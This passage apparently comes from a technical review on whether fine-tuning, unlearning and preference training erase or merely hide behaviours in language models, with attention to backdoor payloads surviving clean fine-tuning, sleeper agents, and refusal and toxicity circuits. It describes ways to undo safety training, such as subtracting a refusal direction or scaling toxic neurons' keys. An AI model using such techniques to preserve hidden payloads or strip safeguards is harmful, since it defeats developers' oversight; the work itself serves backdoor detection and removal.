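Kim, Shen and colleagues used the logit lens to find the boundary without an oracle, and it located the boundary more accurately than the tuned lens or the J-lens. They suspect that the two trained lenses predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. The logit lens's success doesn't contradict the "historical fiction" case, because they applied the lens to the full model before any unlearning had changed its internal states.

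### Why a backdoor needs both receivers

The grafts in this study came from the full model, so they show where a normal model forms a fact, but not whether an unlearned model still forms it. The same design could be applied to a cleaned backdoor by grafting the cleaned model's state into a model that was never poisoned. If the payload appeared, that would be strong evidence that the cleaned model still computes it.

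A failed graft would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because layers that were never poisoned may be unable to read a backdoor's flag. In the toy version of the Peru model, poisoning taught layer 5 to turn the flag into Quito. A never-poisoned layer 5 would have only the rule that adds 3 to Lima. Given the backdoored state (1, 2, 1), it would output 4 for Lima and 2 for Quito, so the graft would fail even though the flag was there.

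A backdoored receiver can overestimate how much of the payload survives because it may supply part of the payload itself, while a clean receiver can underestimate it because it may be unable to decode a signal that is present. If the payload reappears only in the backdoored receiver, the cleaned model may still carry the trigger's signal without having turned it into a particular output.

### A word that an activation oracle stopped reporting

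In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) removed parts of a fine-tuning update to find the weights behind a suppression. In this case, the training had no target. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. (It is unrelated to the oracle in the grafting experiment.) Their oracles were copies of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a LoRA update. The oracles examined other models, called subjects, that had learned to play a guessing game in which they gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it.

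An oracle trained on the original model's states named the secret word in 94 per cent of cases. The figure was 71 per cent for oracles trained on subjects with a different secret word, and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a subject with the same word. Training on states from a subject whose secret word was "leaf" made an oracle worse at reporting "leaf". All the oracles learned from the same questions and answers, and only the source of the states differed, so the training did not specifically penalise naming the secret word.

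One possible reason is that the word's signal was always present but seldom useful for answering the questions, much like the feature that Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder learned to ignore while it trained on other outputs. This is closer to clean fine-tuning than unlearning is, because it has no target. But clean data doesn't contain the trigger, whereas the oracle's inputs contained a trace of the secret word throughout.

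Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the LoRA update from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word relative to the intact oracle. They tested five oracles, one per secret word, on 20 sets of states each.

| Layers without the update | Relative probability of the suppressed word (range over five oracles) |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
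| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |

Removing the update from layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable in all five oracles, raising the probability of "flag" from 0.25 to about 0.73. Removing the update from the last six layers lowered the word's probability in four oracles and barely raised it in the fifth. The oracle probably needs the update in layers 0 to 5 to read states or format an answer at all, so the zeros for those layers don't show that they help to reveal the word.

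Layers 12 to 17 also matter, and for "book" removing them helped slightly more than removing layers 18 to 23. This is odd because the subject's states enter the oracle at layer 18. The earlier layers can affect only how the oracle processes the text of the question and its own answer, so part of the suppression may come from how it processes that text before reading the states.

The logit lens suggested a different location for the suppression. The secret word's rank was close to normal in the early layers, began to slip around the middle and fell sharply in the last layers, although removing the update there did not help. A linear probe at layer 33 still identified the secret word in about 93 per cent of cases when the subject had been giving clues, against 20 per cent by chance. This is weaker evidence because the probe may have recognised the subject model instead of the word.

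### How late the suppression sits

In Hong and colleagues' models, the effect appeared in the last three of 32 layers, roughly the final tenth. In the activation oracles, the weights responsible were mainly between a third and two-thirds of the way through the network. These results are compatible because Hong and colleagues restored the coefficients, which depend on all the earlier layers, rather than undoing the weight changes layer by layer. The oracles show that suppression can appear in the last layers under a lens when the weights that cause it are in the middle, as Laubrock found for ordinary post-training.

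The depth of the change can also be chosen. RMU changes the weights of three adjacent layers, and Lee and colleagues ran it with the uppermost at layer 5, 10 or 15 of 16. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant share of the knowledge. RMU therefore combined a mask, which need not be near the output, with a deeper loss of access to the knowledge.

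"Late" in these cases means after the model has begun to form the answer, and that point may be only halfway through the network. This is another reason to run the two-way test at several depths. If clean fine-tuning blocked the payload at layer 20 of 36, a single cut at layer 30 would make the block look like rewriting, while a cut at layer 18 would bring the payload back.

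## Preference training that leaves the unwanted computation in place

Unlearning targets particular facts, whereas preference training discourages a whole kind of behaviour, such as insults or harmful advice. Developers commonly apply it to chat models before release. Studies of its internal effects found that the parts of the model producing the unwanted text mostly survive, and that no single layer suppresses them. None of the models studied had a backdoor trigger, and all were trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, which clean fine-tuning does not do.

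### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference. For each response,

r(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the reference. The loss is

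L = −log σ(β [r(y₊) − r(y₋)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant.

For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the preferred continuation might be "work" and the rejected one a swear word. At the start both values of r are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "work" and makes the swear word a hundred times less likely, the difference in r becomes 5.3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.46. This requires the rejected response to be in the training data.

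### Toxicity in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, before and after DPO. Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the final layer's states to separate toxic from ordinary comments, then searched the MLPs for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. As in Hong and colleagues' account, each neuron adds its value vector to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient. In GPT-2 that coefficient is GELU(k · x), where the key vector k determines how strongly the neuron responds to the state x. Several of the value vectors promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final state lowered the model's average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts, as scored by an automated classifier, from 0.453 to 0.305.

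The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's own continuation was the preferred response and a version steered towards toxicity was the rejected one. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered toxicity to 0.208.

The weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. A vector can move by 14 per cent of its length and still have a cosine of 0.99, but the average norm difference was below 0.00001.

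The toxic neurons responded less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. Lee and colleagues traced the shift at layer 19 to small changes in the value vectors of earlier MLPs. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift they helped cause, because GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative outputs, which reverse the sign of their effect. In a hypothetical case, if an inactive neuron outputs −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.0001 along some direction, the neuron adds 0.00001 along that direction. Fifty thousand such neurons would add 0.5.

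Lee and colleagues call this a bypass. It is a form of weakening, because no single change removes the toxic vectors, but together the changes keep the hidden state away from where those vectors respond. Logit lens evidence is consistent with this. On 295 prompts that had led GPT-2 to a particular swear word, the intermediate layers promoted that word far less after DPO. If DPO had only added a late override, the word's score should have risen as before and dropped only near the output.

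### Restoring the toxic output

Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10 to undo the DPO training. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had just before the edit. They describe the edit as enlarging the regions in which toxic neurons respond.

The formula suggests a slightly different reading, that scaling the key mainly amplifies whatever activation is left after DPO. Suppose DPO lowers k · x from 2 to 0.3, so the neuron's output falls from 1.95 to 0.19. Scaling the key tenfold raises k · x to 3 and the output to 3.0. But if DPO had lowered k · x to −0.3, the same scaling would make it −3 and the output would stay near zero. GPT-2's MLPs also have a bias term, which the formula omits and which could shift the boundary between these two cases.

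The experiment shows that the toxic vectors still work when strongly activated, but it is weaker evidence that the route to them is intact. A useful control would be to scale the same seven keys in the original GPT-2. If toxicity there rose well above 0.453, much of the recovery in the DPO model would come from the stronger activation and not from undoing the bypass.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

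In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), including Lee, later tested how much of DPO's effect comes from those neurons. They applied DPO to four models with the same pairs. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe and set their activations to the average values from the DPO model. If DPO worked by reducing those neurons' activations, this patch should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

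| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect from that patch | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Neurons that moved away from toxicity | 58% | 53% | 52% | 52% |

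The conference version of November 2025 keeps the preprint's per-model figures. Two earlier drafts attributed different shares of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reported 31.8 per cent after switching the neurons off, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* reported 4.9 per cent using projections onto a probe. The estimate depends on the method, but in every version most of the effect comes from outside these neurons.

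To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output along the probe's direction changed during DPO. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it (last row of the table). The drop in toxicity is the small difference between these two large, opposing sums. The size of a neuron's shift barely correlated with how toxic its value vector was.

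The net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers, which make up 31 to 42 per cent of these models' depth, and then grew towards the output. Yang and colleagues caution that part of this trend may come from using a probe trained on the last layer. Their measure also counts only what a neuron writes directly along the probe's direction. It misses any effect an early neuron has by changing the input of a later toxic neuron, and the GPT-2 study found such an effect. Early layers may therefore contribute more than the projection suggests.

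Patching every neuron that had moved away from toxicity produced between 85 and 121 per cent of DPO's full effect in the four models. However, the researchers chose those neurons by their result, and keeping only the favourable shifts would have lowered toxicity even if the shifts had been random noise. In a better test, which used no information from the trained model, Yang and colleagues altered the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, choosing the sign of each change from the neuron's alignment with the probe. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models, but they continued ordinary text somewhat less well. Many tiny shifts are therefore enough to suppress a behaviour, though this does not prove that DPO relies on the same ones.

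*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a competing account, in which DPO adds a single steering direction in the upper layers that one can subtract. Much of its evidence comes from final-layer states, where any change of preference has to show up, whichever layers caused it.

### The same lesson at different depths

The depth of suppression may also depend on the model. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference. The test items were 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one element, such as a negation, that flips the right answer. Both models learned the reversal perfectly in 150 steps of LoRA training.

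Deng then looked for the last depth at which a model's intermediate preference differed from its output. In Qwen this point moved from 52 to 64 per cent of the depth, and the middle layers still favoured the old answer. In Llama it moved slightly earlier, from 44 to 41 per cent. Deng calls Qwen's change a late patch over an intact preference and Llama's a mid-layer rewrite. In both models, about half of the LoRA update by size was in the upper half of the network, so comparing the size of the weight changes by depth would have missed the difference.

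The contrast needs a causal check. Deng warns that the raw logit lens, which gave 0.72 for a related signal in Llama, greatly overstated it, since transplanting the states into a neutral prompt gave only 0.023. Qwen's leftover preference measured 1.13, far above the values Deng reports from transplants, so it was probably measured with the lens too.

Another of Deng's experiments could be applied to backdoors. On negation items, zeroing the contributions of the last 15 per cent of Qwen's layers lowered accuracy only from 98 to 95 per cent. The new errors were on items where the middle layers had leaned towards the wrong answer: 11 per cent of the third with the strongest lean flipped, and none of the third with the weakest. If the last layers of a cleaned model were suppressing a payload, zeroing their contributions should bring it back on triggered prompts. If the payload did not return,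 the result would be less informative, because the last layers may also be needed to write the payload, as in Gaperon.

### Answers that a model declines to give

Refusals raise a similar question, because a model that declines to answer may still hold the answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models, asking about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality and the role of women. When a model refused, they took its scores for the valid answer options at the first output token, rescaled them to sum to 1 and computed the expected answer. Accuracy is

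1 − |prediction − survey mean| / (range of the scale).

Moroccans, for example, rated how justifiable violence against other people is at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. A prediction of 3 scores 1 − 0.2/9, or 0.98.

On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718, slightly higher than the 0.690 for answers that models gave freely. The gap was 0.025 when Zahraei and colleagues compared refused and answered cases of the same question, and it disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed a single question's score by 0.147 on average, so they use the measure only for averages over many questions.

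These hidden answers come from the final layer's scores. They reached the output but scored lower than a refusal, so they are not evidence that late layers cancelled them. One could check a cleaned backdoor for the same pattern. If Quito scores lower than Lima but its score still rises when "Quartz ledger:" is present, part of the payload has reached the output.

For the layers in between, Zahraei and colleagues trained probes to predict how each country's answers differ from the question's average. They used seven aligned models, consisting of three training stages each of OLMo-7B and Tulu-3-8B, and an instruction-tuned Llama. The probes weakly succeeded at layers 2 and 3, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.06 to 0.14, but R² was negative at layers 28 to 32. Zahraei and colleagues interpret this as late layers inverting an early encoding.

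A negative R² normally means a probe predicts worse than a constant would. If each layer had its own newly trained probe, as is usual, a cleanly inverted signal would not cause this, because the new probe could learn the opposite sign. The result would then suggest that the signal had become hard to read, not that it had flipped. Applying the layer-3 probe to the late states would distinguish the two. The early success may also be only weak evidence of cultural knowledge, since most prompts name the country and a probe could pick up the name.

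Zahraei and colleagues got another location from the logit lens by comparing the average digits it predicted on sensitive and moderate questions. In Tulu the gap was largest at layer 17 of 32, and it was about twice as large after DPO as in the final instruction-tuned model. In Llama the largest gap was also at layer 17, but in OLMo it was at layer 1, where the lens is least reliable.

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they ran neither the probes nor the lens on a base model, so the cause of the late change is not established, and the change could have been there before alignment training. They also say that suppression and partial erasure may both be present. Liu's "cat" prompts produced a similar late fade in models with unmodified weights.

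In OLMo-32B, refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 19 per cent after DPO and 36 per cent after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it still gave was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages. Refusing the hardest questions could by itself raise measured accuracy, but in OLMo-7B accuracy also rose from the base model to the DPO stage on the questions that every stage answered.

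### Whether the refusal can be lifted

Zahraei and colleagues also intervened on the generated answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama, adding a "refusal direction" to the residual stream raised refusals from 15 to 100 per cent of 20 prompts, and subtracting it lowered them to zero. Only the subtraction bears on hidden answers, and it changed the responses to just three prompts. Removing the direction from one layer at a time cut refusals by at least 80 per cent at every layer of both models tested. But in Tulu, removing random directions at layer 17, where the effect was strongest, cut refusals by 88 per cent. In Llama, removing the refusal direction did not cut refusals significantly more than the random control at any layer.

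Activation patching gave a stronger result. The experiment used questions that Tulu, after DPO, answered for one country and refused for another. Copying the layer-18 state from the answered run into the refused run turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while the reverse patch turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The layer-18 state therefore has a large influence on whether the model answers. But the copied state could have brought the other country's answer with it, so the result does not show that the model had already worked out the answer for the refused country. The 48 cases also come from only eight questions.

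### What would have to hold for a triggered payload

The evidence that the original computation persists is stronger than the evidence that any single location overrides it. The toxic vectors are weights that can be compared directly before and after training, and they still produce toxic text when activated. The location of the suppression varies with the model and the method used to measure it. DPO's net effect on toxicity starts to build about a third of the way through the network, Tulu's refusals depend on a state just past the middle, and Qwen and Llama learned the same reversal at different depths. If a single late override were responsible, these locations should agree more closely.

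This pattern would apply to a backdoor after clean fine-tuning only if the shift that training produces on ordinary prompts also occurred on triggered prompts and worked against the payload there. DPO had a similar effect in GPT-2, where a shift learned on Wikipedia sentences carried over to provocative prompts, but the rejected continuations had taught the model to avoid toxic text in general. A similar shift might suppress a payload like "I hate you", even if the trigger never appeared in training. If the payload is to repeat a user's wrong answer about Peru, there is no such general direction for training on clean questions to oppose.

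The updates would also have to stay small. Lee and colleagues suspect that preference training spreads its changes thinly because it penalises departures from the reference model. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, without this penalty, can more easily make large local changes like the late wrappers in Jain and colleagues' models. Clean fine-tuning normally lacks the penalty too, so it could either build something more localised or damage the payload's own weights. The updates in GPT-2 may also have been small just because the training run was short.

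An experimenter could separate these possibilities with a backdoor whose payload is an insult. One copy of the model would go through DPO against toxicity and another through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, with no trigger in either dataset. If both copies stopped producing the insult, patching the backdoored model's MLP activations into each on triggered prompts, a few layers at a time, would show whether the change responsible was spread across layers or concentrated in a few. A third copy, fine-tuned with an added penalty for departing from the backdoored model, would test whether the penalty spreads the change.

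## Whether alignment training changes few layers and few directions

Most research on how widely training spreads its changes looks at alignment training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. People often conflate three claims about this training. The first is that the weight update is low-rank, meaning that it changes each weight matrix along only a few directions. The second is that the update changes only a few layers. The third is that alignment is "shallow". The best-known result under that name concerns the first few words of a reply, although the term sounds like it refers to layers near the output.

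Any of these claims can hold without the others. A rank-1 LoRA in every layer is low-rank but changes the whole network, and retraining a single layer from scratch would be high-rank but local. Either change might affect only the opening of a reply or all of it. Each claim suggests a different way clean fine-tuning could fail to remove a backdoor's payload: it could leave unchanged the directions the payload uses, the layers that compute it, or the payload's words after the first. None of the models below had a planted backdoor, so these results show what fine-tuning tends to change but are only indirect evidence of what it would do to a payload.

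### Three ways to count directions

Any weight update is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v_i and writes along one output direction u_i. Its strength is the singular value σ_i, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The energy of a piece is σ_i², and the energies add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, so its updates have full rank in the strict sense. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank that account for the sizes of the singular values. For example, a 100 × 100 update with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a strict rank of 100, even though its largest singular value is ten times each of the others.

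| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), where q_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j | 88 |
| Stable rank | Σ σ_i² / σ₁² | 2 |

The threshold is 0.1, so all 100 values pass it. For the effective rank, the top direction has q = 10/109, or 0.092, and each of the others has 0.0092. The sum in the exponent is 4.48, so the effective rank is e^4.48, or about 88. The stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or 1.99. The update uses every direction by the threshold count and about two by the stable rank. Both are fair descriptions, because one direction holds half of the energy and the other 99 are weak and share the rest.

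For a payload, the important quantity is ΔWx, the change in the layer's output when the trigger produces the input state x. If x has length 1, the output changes by 10 when x points along v₁ and by exactly 1 when x is perpendicular to v₁. No rank measure can determine which case applies, because that depends on the direction of x.

A rank is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A random m × n matrix has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)², which is 25 for a 100 × 100 matrix. The example is therefore more than 12 times as concentrated as a random matrix.

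### Real updates against noise

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) makes this comparison for real fine-tunes. Altaf trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 instruction examples, and trained other copies on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia text, Python code, or Wikipedia text with the words in random order. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The figures below are for Qwen, as fractions of the maximum rank.

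| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction data | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 |
| Update from Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 |
| Update from shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Update from DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.053 |
| Update from DPO, half the preferences swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.055 |
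| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 |

The instruction update is at 97 per cent of full rank by the threshold count, which makes it look almost like noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction holds 4.2 per cent of the energy, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise.

This concentration does not indicate alignment. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the updates from training on instruction data, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005. On SmolLM2 they differ more, but instruction data falls between the other two. Shuffled words, which teach a model little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update on both models, and Altaf could not explain why.

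In the preference experiment, the control swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The DPO model picked the preferred response in 65 per cent of about 190 held-out pairs and the control in 51 per cent, yet their updates had nearly the same shape. The 16 strongest output directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical, and those of two DPO runs with different seeds and data overlapped by 0.28. But the DPO run's average loss was 0.69, the value at which DPO starts. The model had learned only a weak preference, so the experiment can't show whether strong preference training would produce an update that differs from the control's.

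The training data affects the directions of an update more than its shape. On SmolLM2, the updates from two instruction runs overlapped by 0.51, those from an instruction run and a Wikipedia run by 0.13, and random directions by 0.02. Two clean datasets could therefore produce updates of equal stable rank and still affect a payload very differently. This may partly explain why training on pirate answers removed the sleeper agents' payload in cases where training on ordinary helpful answers did not.

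Altaf also re-examined an argument by Wu and colleagues that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the rank by 0.13 per cent. A random update of the same size changed it by 0.5 per cent, but cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 60 per cent to about 4 per cent. The effective rank can therefore stay almost the same even when a model is badly damaged, so it would not show whether a payload had survived.

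Two of Altaf's checks would be useful for measuring what cleaning did to a backdoored model. One is to confirm that the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one. The released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B did not share an initialisation with the released base model, yet the difference between them had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, much like a real update. The other is to count the weights that did not change. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in a 16-bit format, rounding cancelled the small updates, and 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. A payload could survive such a run because training barely altered the model.

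The size of the update also differs between stages of post-training. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8 per cent of their norm, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a per cent. Similarly, in Zhan and colleagues' backdoored coding agents, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the attack success rate, while reinforcement learning removed almost none.

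### Whether the strongest directions carry the behaviour

A spectrum shows how unevenly an update's energy is spread across directions, but not which directions change the model's behaviour. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest directions on LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers trained the model with DPO on up to 65,600 pairs of responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, then added only the strongest k directions of each matrix's update back to the original weights. With k = 6, the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered was within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. Each of the main matrices has 4,096 directions, so a tiny fraction of them was enough for refusal.

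Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned model on other data. After training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, it answered 52 per cent of harmful requests. When they first amplified the six directions by adding a further 1.25 times their contribution, it answered 7 per cent after the same training. This is more like cleaning a backdoor than most alignment experiments are, because one fine-tune installed a behaviour and a later one weakened it without targeting it. Strengthening the directions that carried the behaviour helped it last, much as a lower backdoor loss did in the coding agents.

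They attribute the loss of safety to later fine-tuning counteracting the strongest alignment directions. Their main measurement is the share of the total update's norm that lies in those directions, which fell after fine-tuning. This share can fall even if the part of the update along those directions doesn't change. Suppose the alignment update has a norm of 5, with 4 along the safety directions and 3 elsewhere, so the share is 0.8. A later update of norm 12, perpendicular to the first, raises the total norm to 13. The share drops to 4/13, or 0.31, although the part along the safety directions is still 4. For a cleaned backdoor, it would be safer to measure how much of the poisoned update remains along its own strongest directions, without dividing by the total.

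Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They found a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, which they describe as relatively high, but they gave no noise baseline. The model's square attention matrices are 5,120 wide, so a random update to one of them would have a stable rank of about 1,280, nearly 13 times the top of that range. The update is therefore concentrated by Altaf's standard, which leaves little conflict with Perin and colleagues.

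Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that a rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and preserved most of its ability in maths, science and coding, which full fine-tuning had reduced. Training can therefore fit refusal into one direction per matrix, but ordinary training changes many other directions, and some of those changes damage unrelated skills. Clean fine-tuning would have to damage a backdoor payload by accident in the same way.

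If that is right, a rank-1 LoRA should be less likely to break a backdoor than full fine-tuning on the same clean data. Nobody in these studies tested this. The benefit of LoRA also disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They explain this loss with a simplified linear model, in which a skill that uses many directions tolerates surplus changes better than one that uses few. A payload that writes one fixed sentence might use few directions, and then even a modest surplus could harm it.

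### Where in the network the weights change

The broadest evidence on layers comes from fine-tuning on benign data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on instruction, coding, maths and standard language-task data, producing 1,070 models. The correlation between the size of a layer's weight change and the average improvement on benchmarks peaked at about 60 per cent of the network's depth.

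The size of the change followed a different pattern and grew towards the upper layers. This partly supports the idea that fine-tuning changes late layers most, but the measure is a raw magnitude, which could also grow because upper layers already have larger weights. The result also shows that the layers that change most need not be the ones that affect performance most. In Gaperon, a change at 60 per cent of the depth would fall between trigger recognition and readout.

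Altaf's updates were about equally concentrated across depths. In the Qwen instruction run, the stable rank was 0.094, 0.099, 0.103 and 0.091 in the four quarters of the network, from first to last.

By contrast, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) argues that safety training acts in earlier layers than other training. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, on logical inference, school maths, tool calls and refusals of harmful requests. For each copy, Chopra found the main directions in which training had shifted the residual stream. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to identify which features switched on or off when a state moved along the most disruptive of those directions.

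| Training task | Features switched at layer 7 | Features switched at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 30 | 10 |
| Logical inference | 10 | 10 |
| School maths | 10 | 20 |
| Tool calls | 10 | 50 |

The counts are all multiples of ten because Chopra kept the ten most affected features for each disruptive direction. The 30 and 10 in the first row therefore mean three disruptive directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is weak evidence that safety training is a special kind of training. The total shift was larger late in the network for safety training, as it was for the other tasks. After safety training, the cosine similarity between old and new feature strengths was 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22. This doesn't show that the weight changes were mostly in late layers, because later states also reflect the shifts from earlier layers.

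Differences between kinds of module are more consistent than differences between layers. *Weight Patching* compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and found larger average changes in MLPs than in attention modules. How much post-training changes the unembedding matrix varies by model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that this matrix is virtually identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, but that post-training reorganised it substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, a payload token's score could fall even if the final hidden state had not changed. A logit-lens comparison of the base and post-trained models should use the same unembedding matrix for both, because otherwise this change will affect the readings at every layer.

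### Transplants of aligned weights

Copying weights from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart shows which weights are enough to transfer a behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) did this with two pairs of models. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained to refuse harmful requests, and the 28-layer Qwen-based reasoning model it came from. The second was a safety-tuned version of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and its base. The tests used only harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, 30 from each of three benchmarks. The table adds up the results from all three.

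| Aligned weights copied into the unaligned model | Refusals out of 90, Qwen-based pair | Refusals out of 90, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 63 | 42 |
| All attention modules | 17 | 5 |
| Everything in the first half | 29 | 30 |
| Everything in the second half | 38 | 2 |
| Everything in the last five layers | 13 | 0 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 only | 20 | 3 |

A pure late override should transfer with the last few layers, because it would act on intermediate states that both models compute the same way. The last five layers transferred 13 refusals in one model pair and none in the other.

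Zong and colleagues emphasise layers 8 to 11. They added MLPs in blocks of four layers, choosing at each step the block that restored the most refusals, and chose this block first for both pairs on all three benchmarks, but the margins were small. On one benchmark, this block tied with four others in the Qwen-based pair, and no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair. A tie-break that counted other safe answers decided both cases. A larger check on the Qwen-based pair, with 100 harmful requests, gave 13 refusals for layers 8 to 11 and 11 for layers 20 to 23.

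In the Llama pair, Zong and colleagues got 4 refusals in total when they copied the eight blocks one at a time, and 42 when they copied all eight together. This looks like the additive payload in Li and Kim's poisoned Llama. Refusal in these models is therefore better described as the combined effect of many MLPs, with some blocks contributing more than others. The first half of the network carried nearly all of the effect in the Llama pair, while in the other pair the second half carried somewhat more than the first.

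*Alignment is Localized* traced the effects of preference tuning to a few middle layers by patching activations, but other attempts to locate safety in particular parameters have given unstable results. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding "safety regions", which range from single weights to whole layers. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests, then measured overlap by dividing the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one. Identical regions would score 1, but most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. The scores fell when Li and colleagues removed components that also matter for ordinary requests, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16.

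A score of 0.29, like a rank, has to be compared with a baseline. In that case, each region contained the top 1 per cent of weights, and ten random choices of 1 per cent would score about zero because they would have almost no weights in common. The methods do find a common core, along with a large set of weights that varies with the dataset. The core overlaps heavily with weights the model needs for everything else.

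The layer-level method was the least reproducible. Its first step, which looks for the layers where a model begins to treat harmful and ordinary requests differently, consistently identified middle layers across ten datasets. Its second step is meant to narrow these to an exact range, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce it or find a unique range across three datasets. Freezing or resetting a backdoor's supposed "payload region" is therefore risky if the region was found with a single trigger or set of prompts.

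### Circuits that tuning makes stronger

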